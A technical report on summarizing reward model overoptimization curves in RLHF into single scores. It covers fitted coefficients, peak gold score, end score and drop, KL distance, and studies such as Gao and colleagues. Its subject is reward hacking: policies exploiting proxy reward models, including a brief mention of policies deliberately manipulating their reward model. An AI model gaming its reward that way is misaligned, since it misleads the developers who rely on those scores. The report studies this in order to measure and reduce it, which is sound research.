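# Single-number robustness scores for reward model overoptimization curves

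## What is an overoptimization curve, and why reduce it to one number?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to score that answer higher. The reward model then stands in for human judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, developers optimize a separate language model, the policy, so that its answers earn high rewards. The initial policy is the policy before this optimization.

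A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes, and optimization pushes the policy toward answers the reward model overrates. Researchers therefore track two scores. The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score, which optimization raises directly. The gold reward is the score they treat as the truth, which may come from human judgment, a correctness check, or a larger reward model. An overoptimization curve plots the mean of each score over a set of prompts against the amount of optimization. Usually the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises, levels off, and may then fall. This fall is overoptimization, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

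In a recent example, *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with a cheap language model grading each answer against a list of written criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge (the proxy) and a stronger one (the gold standard) graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, while the gold score fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600.

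The gold reward often rises and then falls, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, notes that it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A summary number designed for a curve with a single peak may mean little for these other shapes.

### The horizontal axis

Most of the studies optimize in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the initial policy produces n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest proxy reward. Nothing is trained, and a larger n means more optimization. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy's weights in many small steps that each make highly rewarded answers a little more likely.

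Researchers plot the amount of optimization as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one, or KL distance for short. It is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of log(p/q), where p is the probability of the answer under the optimized policy and q is its probability under the initial policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which one samples from the initial policy until an answer falls into a chosen set. The KL distance is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the initial policy. If that probability is 1 in 100, the KL distance is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

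For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL distance between best-of-n and the initial policy, let u be the fraction of the initial policy's answers that a given answer beats on proxy reward. Under the initial policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks the largest of n such draws, which has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log of the density ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. Under best-of-n, the mean of log u is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, log 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the KL distance is 1.84 nats. Increasing n to 1,024 takes 64 times as many answers but adds only 4.1 nats.

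The argument assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is an upper bound. In their example, the initial policy has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. The KL divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the initial policy is unlikely to repeat an answer within n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form text but not for one-word answers.

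PPO has no such formula, so researchers estimate the KL distance from sampled answers. KL also grows at very different rates under the two methods, so the axis is reliable only for comparing runs of the same method.

Plots normally show the square root of the KL distance, d = √KL. For n = 16, d is 1.35. KL behaves like a squared distance, in that moving the policy twice as far roughly quadruples it when the changes are small. Using d also turns a theoretical limit on reward gains into a straight line. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models optimization as a choice among answers with independent, normally distributed gold rewards of standard deviation σ. It proves that a policy at KL distance K can gain at most σ√(2K) over the initial policy, which equals √2·σd.

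### The synthetic set-up

Measuring the gold curve with human judges is expensive, because each point needs many judgments and the differences are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of the human judges, and most later work on these curves builds on its design.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold standard. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The paper held out a tenth of them for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. It then optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and recorded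 the proxy and gold scores throughout. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments.

For best-of-n, the whole curve can be computed from a single pool of answers per prompt. Suppose the pool holds N answers, sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward. The answer in position i has the highest proxy reward in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of all subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these fractions gives the expected gold reward for every n up to N, with much less noise than drawing fresh groups of n.

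The design replaces true human preferences with a gold reward model, which is easier to query. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that their curves measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the proxy and gold models may share errors because both are reward models.

Later studies have varied almost every part of this setup. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation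 Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 existing reward models as proxies instead of training their own. On mathematics problems, one of their two gold standards was the correctness of the final answer.

### Centering and scaling

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. The usual training method fits the probability that answer a beats answer b as a function of the difference between their rewards, r(a) − r(b). Adding 5 to every reward changes no difference, so the data cannot determine the zero point. Such a shift is harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy is wrong about every answer, yet best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant from each reward model so that the initial policy has a mean reward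 of 0. Every curve then starts at the origin, and its height is the gain over the initial policy.

The scores also need a fixed unit. Gao and colleagues divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold reward of 0.5 means half a standard deviation. A proxy trained on labels that record only which response was preferred can misjudge the size of reward differences, because the labels don't show how strong the preference was. After the experiments, the team therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor that made its preference probabilities best match the gold model's on validation data. Aouad and colleagues likewise measure gains from the mean at n = 1 and divide by a fixed gold standard deviation.

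Shifting scores or multiplying them by a positive number preserves their order, so it doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects. It does change any quantity that compares the proxy curve with the gold curve. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering of the answers when comparisons are the only evidence. If no such reward exists, the distance between the two curves depends partly on a convention. Yang and colleagues report the gap between their two judges but don't interpret its size. They treat the divergence of the curves during training as the sign of a problem, because a fixed bias in either judge cannot produce it.

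### Two invented reward models

This report uses two hypothetical reward models, A and B, as examples throughout, with invented numbers. Each model has a gold curve and a proxy curve of the form d(α − βd), which Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n gold scores. Model A's gold curve has α = 0.60 and β = 0.12, and its proxy curve has α = 0.90 and β = 0.05. Model B's gold curve has α = 0.80 and β = 0.20, and its proxy curve has α = 1.00 and β = 0.05.

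| d | KL (nats) | n, roughly | A: proxy | A: gold | B: proxy | B: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.60 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.25 | 0.72 | 2.55 | 0.60 |

Model B's gold curve rises steeply from the origin to its highest point, 0.80 at d = 2. That height is the peak gold score, and the KL distance at which it occurs, here 4 nats, is the peak KL. If the experiment stops at d = 3, the end score is 0.60 and the drop from the peak is 0.20. Model A's curve rises more slowly and peaks between d = 2 and d = 3.

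The comparison depends heavily on the range limit, k, which is the value of d at which measurement stops. With k = 2, B is ahead of A at every point and neither declines within the measured range. With k = 3, the curves have crossed and A finishes ahead. The proxy's unit also matters. Doubling all of A's proxy scores would change none of its best-of-n answers, but it would increase the distance between A's two curves at d = 2 from 0.88 to 2.48.

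### From a curve to a number

The standard single-number test for reward models is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. It takes little compute, but it tests the model only on answers already collected, and optimization moves the policy toward different ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, makes the general point that accuracy on one distribution of answers does not guarantee accuracy on the distribution that the optimized policy produces.

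Ranking accuracy correlated weakly at best with the gold reward gained in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation stayed below 0.4, even for versions of the accuracy measure adapted to the policy, and was negative in some settings. Coste and colleagues found that validation loss, a related measure of fit to held-out comparisons, was no better a guide. Among reward models trained on the same data, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

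The advantage of an overoptimization curve over such tests is that it shows the optimization itself. But curves are hard to work with when there are many of them. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether overoptimization predicts the final policy's performance across their reward models, and found that trend graphs gave no clear way to compute a correlation. Aouad and colleagues needed one value per reward model to study the effect of the number of training comparisons, so they used the peak gold score. Even two reward models may be hard to rank by eye, as with A and B, whose curves cross.

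The proposed numbers fall into four families:

- the fitted coefficients α and β, which describe the early gain and the later loss on the gold curve;
- the peak gold score, often reported together with the end score or the drop;
- the peak KL, which tells how far optimization can go before the gold reward turns down;
- the normalized gap area, γ, which is the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve.

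Each single-number score discards most of the curve, so the choice among them depends on what the score is for. At a minimum, choosing the reward model with the best score should give a developer a better policy than choosing by ranking accuracy or at random.

The number should also be reproducible when somebody reruns the experiment with a new seed, the random starting number of a training or sampling run. The reward models that Coste and colleagues compared differed only in their seeds, yet their curves differed qualitatively. Repeating the experiment also takes a lot of computation. Sampling 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them took that team about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, and Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 model runs to evaluate one reward model.

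Finally, the score should carry over to settings other than the one that produced it. A developer may well measure the curve with best-of-n on a small policy, against a gold reward model, and then train a larger policy with PPO for human users. Shang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the score will carry over. In their analysis, the same reward model error can be harmful, harmless or even helpful, depending on which answers the initial policy already favors and how the learning algorithm shifts probability among them.

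## What do the fitted coefficients α and β tell us?

The oldest way to summarize an overoptimization curve is to fit a formula to it and report the coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that the mean gold reward R follows a different formula for each way of optimizing. For best-of-n sampling it is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning with PPO it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both curves start from zero, the mean gold reward of the initial policy. Broadly, α makes the curve rise and β bends it back down.

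### Where the formulas put the peak

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d* = α/(2β)

and putting this value back into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). For the invented Model A, with α = 0.60 and β = 0.12, the peak lies at d = 2.5 and has a height of 0.75. For Model B, with α = 0.80 and β = 0.20, it lies at d = 2 and has a height of 0.80.

Neither α nor β alone is therefore enough to rank reward models. Model A has the smaller β, which suggests it is more robust, but it also has the lower peak. Model B has the larger α but is behind Model A at d = 3.

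It is also easy to confuse the location of the peak with its height. In the caption of a plot of predicted maximum gold scores, Gao and colleagues give the maximum as α/(2β), which is the location. The same caption appears in the version published at ICML 2023. The error may be confined to the caption, but anyone who copies the formula would score Model A at 2.5 and Model B at 2.0 and rank them in the wrong order. The ratio α/(2β) cannot be a reward, because multiplying every gold score by ten multiplies both α and β by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged.

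For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak of the RL curve, α − β log d* equals β, so the peak's height is βd*. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, which makes it very sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 0.60 and β = 0.20, the peak KL is about 55 nats. Reducing β by 10%, to 0.18, raises it to about 106 nats. Under the best-of-n formula, the same reduction raises the peak KL by only 23%.

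Each formula has just two coefficients, so the location and height of the peak determine the whole curve. If x = d/d*, the gold reward as a fraction of its peak is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever α and β are. At twice the peak distance, the gold reward is back to its starting value under the best-of-n formula, but is still 61% of its peak under the reinforcement learning formula. Neither formula fits well if the gold curve levels off without falling, or falls and then recovers.

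If the formula holds, α and β contain the same information as the peak. Fitting them has the advantage of using every point on the curve, and the fit can be extended beyond the measured range. However, the coefficients describe a different curve from the observed one if the formula does not hold.

### Why α and β from the two formulas are not comparable

Suppose that a best-of-n curve and a PPO curve both peak at d = 3 with a height of 0.90. The best-of-n formula then has α = 0.60 and β = 0.10, while the PPO formula has α = 0.63 and β = 0.30, so β is three times as large under PPO. In general, when the two curves have the same peak, the PPO β is d* times the best-of-n β, where d* is the value of d at the peak.

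The coefficients also have different meanings in the two formulas. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the origin, or the initial gain in gold reward per unit of d. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at the origin, and its α is the height of the curve at d = 1, where log d is zero. A larger β raises the PPO curve when d is below 1, because log d is negative there, and lowers it when d is above 1.

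This dependence on the point d = 1 ties the PPO coefficients to the unit of KL distance. If researchers measured KL in bits instead of nats, d = 1 would correspond to a different policy, and the new α would depend on both the old α and the old β. For best-of-n, changing the unit only multiplies each coefficient by a constant, so it cannot change which of two reward models has the larger α.

### How the formulas were chosen and tested

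Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by experiment and did not derive them from a theory. The best-of-n formula passed the more demanding test. They settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and judged its predictions accurate. Generating sixty times as many answers takes much more computation, but it extends the plot only modestly, from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2.

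The test of the PPO formula was weaker. According to the published version, the team chose this formula after seeing the entire data set. They then fitted α and β only to the low-KL part of each curve and checked the extrapolation against the rest. This tests the coefficients, but the higher-KL data had already influenced the choice of formula.

The infinite slope at the origin is an obvious defect of the PPO formula, since a tiny change in the policy should not produce an outsized gain. Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably does not hold there. They tried two alternatives with a finite slope:

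- d(α − β log(1 + d)) has slope α at the origin but extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would add a third coefficient.
- d(α − βd^c), with a fitted exponent c, also needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of c, at which this formula closely approximates the logarithmic one.

The second result somewhat supports using a logarithm, because a more flexible formula was close to logarithmic when fitted, but it doesn't explain why the gold reward should follow that form.

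Both formulas describe averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold reward can fluctuate in a way that no choice of α and β would reproduce, as it did for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" in the best-of-n experiment. With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected one about a pothole, which scored 0.55.

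No formula the team tried fit the proxy reward as well as the gold formulas fit the gold reward. For best-of-n, the proxy curve looked like a straight line in d, but it bends slightly, and a linear fit worked poorly. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave much lower values of β for best-of-n, as expected for a curve that keeps rising. But for both methods, these fits systematically underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL. Coefficients fitted to proxy curves are therefore less trustworthy than those fitted to gold curves, which matters for any score that compares the two.

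The horizontal axis, d, is another source of error. If the initial policy often gives the same response to a prompt, the KL formula for best-of-n makes d too large. This stretches the curve horizontally, so the fit underestimates both α and β.

Coste and colleagues had trouble observing the decline with best-of-n, so they trained the proxies on partly mislabeled data. When a curve has not yet turned down, the data constrain β only weakly, and a fitted peak is an extrapolation.

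### How α and β change with size and data

Gao and colleagues varied only the number of parameters in the reward model, keeping the policy and the training comparisons fixed. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. They left out two even smaller reward models, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend.

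For PPO, a single value of α fitted all the reward models, and only β changed with reward model size. Since α is the curve's height at d = 1, all the fitted PPO curves pass through the same point there and differ in how they bend afterwards. α is the same across models only when KL is measured in nats, because in another unit it would vary with β.

For both methods, β fell as the reward models grew. If α is fixed and the PPO peak lies beyond d = 1, a smaller β makes the peak later and higher. These trends originally made the coefficients attractive because they let a developer predict the gold curve of a large reward model from experiments on small ones.

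Part of the fall in β may come from the experiment itself. The team adds in the published version that a synthetic gold standard can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. If large proxies share more of the gold model's errors, their gold curves will decline less than curves based on human judgment would, and β will be too small for the reward models that seem most robust.

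α and β varied less smoothly with the amount of training data than with model size, although policies optimized against reward models trained on more comparisons still reached higher gold scores and overoptimized less. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly improved on chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether the small data sets allowed too few training steps, and found that repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

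Aouad and colleagues cite this untidiness as the gap their work fills. They used the peak gold score, which does not require a formula for the whole curve, instead of refitting α and β for each amount of data.

### Is α a measure of noise and β of unfamiliar answers?

Gao and colleagues also proposed a causal interpretation of the coefficients, based on David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. In the regressional type, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus random noise, so optimization partly selects answers whose scores are inflated by noise. In the extremal type, optimization reaches answers unlike those in the training data, and the proxy no longer tracks their quality. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it stops helping.

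*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* interprets the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. The 2022 version also expects extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for β, and interprets the decrease in β with reward model size as an improvement in robustness. The published version keeps the interpretation of α but omits the passage on β.

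The mathematics partly supports the first interpretation. Suppose that gold rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², and that the proxy adds independent normal noise with variance τ². With both means at zero, an answer with proxy reward c has an expected gold reward of

c · σ²/(σ² + τ²)

This is a constant fraction of the proxy reward, so the gold reward rises whenever the proxy reward does.

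Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest proxy reward from n normal draws. The expected proxy reward of that answer, in standard deviations, is about 1.3 times d for n between 2 and 1,000. The gold curve is therefore almost a straight line with slope 1.3ρσ, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold rewards and σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among answers to the same prompt. Noise of this kind lowers α and produces no β. If gold scores are in units of σ, Model A's α of 0.60 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.46, and Model B's α of 0.80 to about 0.62.

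The gap between the two slopes is a poorer measure of noise than α because it depends on the scale of the proxy. In this model, multiplying the proxy by σ²/(σ² + τ²) makes the proxy and gold curves coincide, even though the noise remains and best-of-n selects the same answers. The rescaling that Gao and colleagues apply to their proxies also narrows the gap, since it shrinks the scores of a noisy proxy.

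Causal Goodhart can also resemble noise. It occurs when the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so we could not use a low α to distinguish the two.

The interpretation of β is harder to defend. A falling gold curve rules out the model with normal noise, but it does not show which model should replace it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could be responsible. Suppose, for example, that a proxy scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and gives the remaining one a random score higher than all the others, regardless of its quality. If gold rewards are normally distributed, the mean gold reward under best-of-n is about 1.5 standard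 deviations at n = 10, 2.3 at n = 100 and 1.2 at n = 1,000. By n = 10,000 it is practically zero, because almost every group of answers contains one of the errors. A fit to this curve would give a clearly positive β, although the errors are noise, unrelated to any feature of the answers.

The phrase "outside the training distribution" is also unclear for best-of-n. All candidate answers come from the initial policy, and in the synthetic set-up the training comparisons also consist of policy answers, so optimization can at most select rare answers that the comparisons barely covered. But PPO can make the policy write answers that the initial policy would almost never produce. The same explanation of β therefore refers to different situations in the two methods.

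Coste and colleagues used label noise to make the decline visible, which makes the division even less clear. Random errors in the training data can therefore affect the part of the curve that β describes, perhaps because they leave the reward model with larger errors on rare answers.

Evidence from outside these fits suggests that simple noise is not the whole explanation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?* (2024), a different paper from the similarly titled one by Kim and colleagues, derived a relationship between ranking accuracy and lost reward, assuming that only normal, regressional noise is at work. Under that assumption, accuracy largely determines how much a reward model overoptimizes. In the experiments, however, reward models of similar accuracy behaved quite differently. According to the paper's slides, other Goodhart effects may be involved,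 but the slides do not identify which.

The distinction has practical consequences for retraining. Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and train a new reward model, then repeat the process. Gao and colleagues worked out what their PPO formula implies if the total distance d is divided equally among k such rounds. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

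d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold reward but does not reduce the losses reflected in α. With β = 0.20, d = 5 and four rounds (k = 4), the extra gain is about 1.4 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left testing these assumptions to future work, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds are very short.

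They also warn against extrapolating to more capable policies. A policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model could break the trends altogether, and they considered the models in their experiments too weak to do this.

### Fits without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model, to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether the PPO formula also describes such training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the penalty that keeps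 the policy close to its starting point.

The experiments used a win rate in place of a gold reward, measured as the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the data set. The win rate typically rose and then fell as the KL distance increased. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none.

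The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula apart from a possible constant term, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The experiment therefore supports using d as the horizontal axis but gives little reason to prefer one formula over the other.

The coefficients cannot be compared directly with those from the earlier work. They are fitted to win rates, which cannot exceed 100% and are already above zero for the initial policy, so α and β no longer measure a gain in standard deviations of gold reward. Each fit also combines separate training runs with different penalties, whereas a PPO curve in the original experiments follows a single run as it trains.

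The familiar shape may have a different cause here too. Rafailov and colleagues point out that finite preference data leave the training objective of these algorithms underdetermined. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons of the first and second. Any policy that gives these two answers equal probability is optimal, even if it puts almost all its probability on the third, which is absent from the data. If direct alignment fails this way, a formula developed for PPO can fit curves that arise differently, so a good fit is weak evidence about the cause.

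More recent work has extended the formula but has not tested it much more rigorously. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a direct alignment method that stops learning from a pair of answers once the policy favors the preferred one by a set margin. They applied the PPO formula to win rates on two chat benchmarks, using models of 8 and 9 billion parameters and six settings of the margin. They replaced d with the average margin reached in training, measured as a difference in log-probability per token, which does not require comparison with an initial policy. They call the fit accurate but give no error figure and do not compare it with any other formula. The fit shows that a single-humped curve suits the data, but the resulting α and β are in new units and cannot be compared with those from a KL axis.

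Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) are more cautious and call their scaling fits descriptive in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies on creative writing with a version of DPO in which a language model judges new pairs of answers throughout training. Their gold scores are Elo ratings computed from a larger judge's pairwise comparisons. Each judge's ratings form a separate scale, so coefficients fitted to different judges' ratings could not be compared directly.

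## What does the highest gold score measure?

The peak gold score is the highest value on the gold curve. It measures the improvement a developer would get by optimizing against the reward model and stopping at that point.

Researchers average the gold reward over all prompts at each amount of optimization, then take the highest average. Picking the best amount of optimization separately for each prompt would give a higher score, but no developer could achieve that score without knowing the gold rewards.

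### Observed and fitted peaks

The observed peak is the highest gold score among the measured points. It needs no formula, but it can miss the top of the curve if the points are far apart. If Model A is measured only at d = 1, 2 and 3, its observed peak is 0.72, although its curve reaches 0.75 at d = 2.5. Model B's curve peaks at a measured point, so its observed peak is the true 0.80. Missing the top is a minor problem for best-of-n, where one pool of answers gives the score at every value of n, and a larger one for PPO, where the saved checkpoints may be far apart.

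The fitted peak is the maximum of a formula fitted to the points. For best-of-n, for example, it is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues plotted the observed maxima for every combination of reward model size and amount of data, and used their best-of-n formula to predict the maxima for different sizes.

A fitted peak smooths out noise, but it may lie outside the measured range. Suppose a test stops at n = 32, where d is 1.58. Both invented models are still improving there, and their highest observed scores are 0.65 and 0.76. The formula would give peaks of 0.75 and 0.80, both at values of d beyond those tested.

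In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers sampled. Suppose a proxy misjudges only the answers it ranks in the top fraction δ. Best-of-n seldom selects such an answer until n approaches 1/δ, so the errors can change the mean gold reward by at most nδ times the range of possible gold rewards. If the errors affect one answer in 10,000, the change at n = 32 is at most about 0.3% of the range, which is too small to notice. At n = 10,000, the same answers make up about 63% of the selections. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction up to n = 60,000 shows that a fitted peak can be right, but the measured points cannot guarantee it.

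An observed peak also cannot be negative, because the curve includes the initial policy, at n = 1. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with up to 32 answers per prompt. On a coding benchmark, three of the models made the results worse as soon as n exceeded 1. By n = 32, the share of correct programs had fallen by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 percentage points. All three have a peak gold score of zero, the same as a reward model that picks answers at random.

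### The end score and the drop

The peak gold score does not depend on anything that happens after the peak. Two other numbers describe that part of the curve: the end score, which is the gain in gold reward at the strongest optimization tested, and the drop from the peak score to the end score.

For the invented models, the three numbers depend on the range limit k as follows:

| Range limit | A: peak | A: end | A: drop | B: peak | B: end | B: drop |
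|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| k = 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| k = 4 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

If a gold curve has only one peak, extending the range past it doesn't change the peak gold score, but the end score and the drop keep changing. The two gold curves cross at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, so Model B has the higher end score if the test stops before that point, and Model A does if it stops after. An end score or drop therefore means little unless the range limit is reported with it.

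The drop is also a poor score by itself. A reward model that picks answers at random has a flat gold curve and a drop of zero, which looks like perfect robustness. A good reward model whose gold curve has not yet turned down also has a drop of zero. Gui and colleagues avoid confusion in the second case by not reporting a drop when the highest point is at the end of the range.

Random variation alone will also usually produce a positive drop, because the peak is defined as the highest point. Gui and colleagues count a decline only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop, widened to allow for comparing many values of n, lies above zero. In one experiment, a reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and then fell by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. When it was given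 only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8, so only the second result is good evidence of overoptimization.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes both the maximum and the end score in its benchmark, and describes the maximum as "relatively agnostic to over-optimization". The maximum can be high even if further optimization against the same reward model makes the policy worse.

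In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ordinary web text, treating the real continuation of a passage as the preferred answer and continuations of other passages as rejected ones. They used the models to pick one of n answers to school mathematics problems, with n up to 32. One version had a penalty that kept its scores close to zero, and its accuracy rose with n before leveling off. The version without the penalty peaked at a small n, and its accuracy later fell below that of random selection. Judged by the highest accuracy on the curve, this second version was still 2.8 percentage points better than the same model before training.

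In reinforcement learning, too, runs with similar peak gold scores can differ greatly in how far they fall afterward. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a variant that ignores a random 30% or 50% of the grading criteria at each step. For an 8-billion-parameter policy answering science questions, the peak gold scores were 67.5% with all criteria, 69.4% with 30% left out and 69.8% with 50% left out. All three runs peaked near step 200. By step 600 they had fallen by 21.5, 18.0 and 16.4 points.

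The highest gold score and the end score can rank two training methods in opposite orders. For a 4-billion-parameter policy on the same questions, ordinary training had a slightly higher peak than the 30% variant, 63.2% against 62.6%. Over steps 400 to 600, however, ordinary training had a mean gold score of 41.6%, against 47.0% for the variant. A mean over several late checkpoints is a useful end score because a single checkpoint may be unusually good or bad.

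### Can a developer stop at the peak?

The peak gold score is the right measure only if the developer can find the peak and stop there, by choosing n in best-of-n or a checkpoint in PPO. A KL penalty may serve the same purpose in PPO. Gao and colleagues found that it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Finding the peak requires gold scores, which the developer may have for only a small set of prompts. Gui and colleagues tested whether a stopping point chosen on some prompts also works on others. They split each task's prompts in half. On one half, they checked whether the answers with the highest proxy rewards were worse than average, and if so they chose a lower limit on n. They then measured this limit's benefit on the other half.

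The limit improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations of reward model and task, compared with always using n = 32. For the six combinations whose highest-ranked answers were worse than average, the improvement was 9.2 points. Stopping early helped a lot in a few cases and made little difference in most, at least up to n = 32.

### How does the peak depend on the amount of data?

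The main theoretical result of Aouad and colleagues is that the best achievable gain is of the order

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL distance the policy may move. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain.

In their model, gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the policy can learn about them only from the M comparisons.

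The KL budget limits the gain to σ√(2K) because a policy close to the initial one cannot concentrate on very rare answers. If the initial policy gives an answer once in e^K attempts, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of K nats from the initial policy, and the best of e^K normal draws lies roughly σ√(2K) above the mean. In the proof, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

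The data limit the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. Even a policy that identified the best of the 2M compared answers would gain only about σ√(2 log 2M). The maximum of many normal draws grows slowly with their number, so each doubling of the data helps less than the one before.

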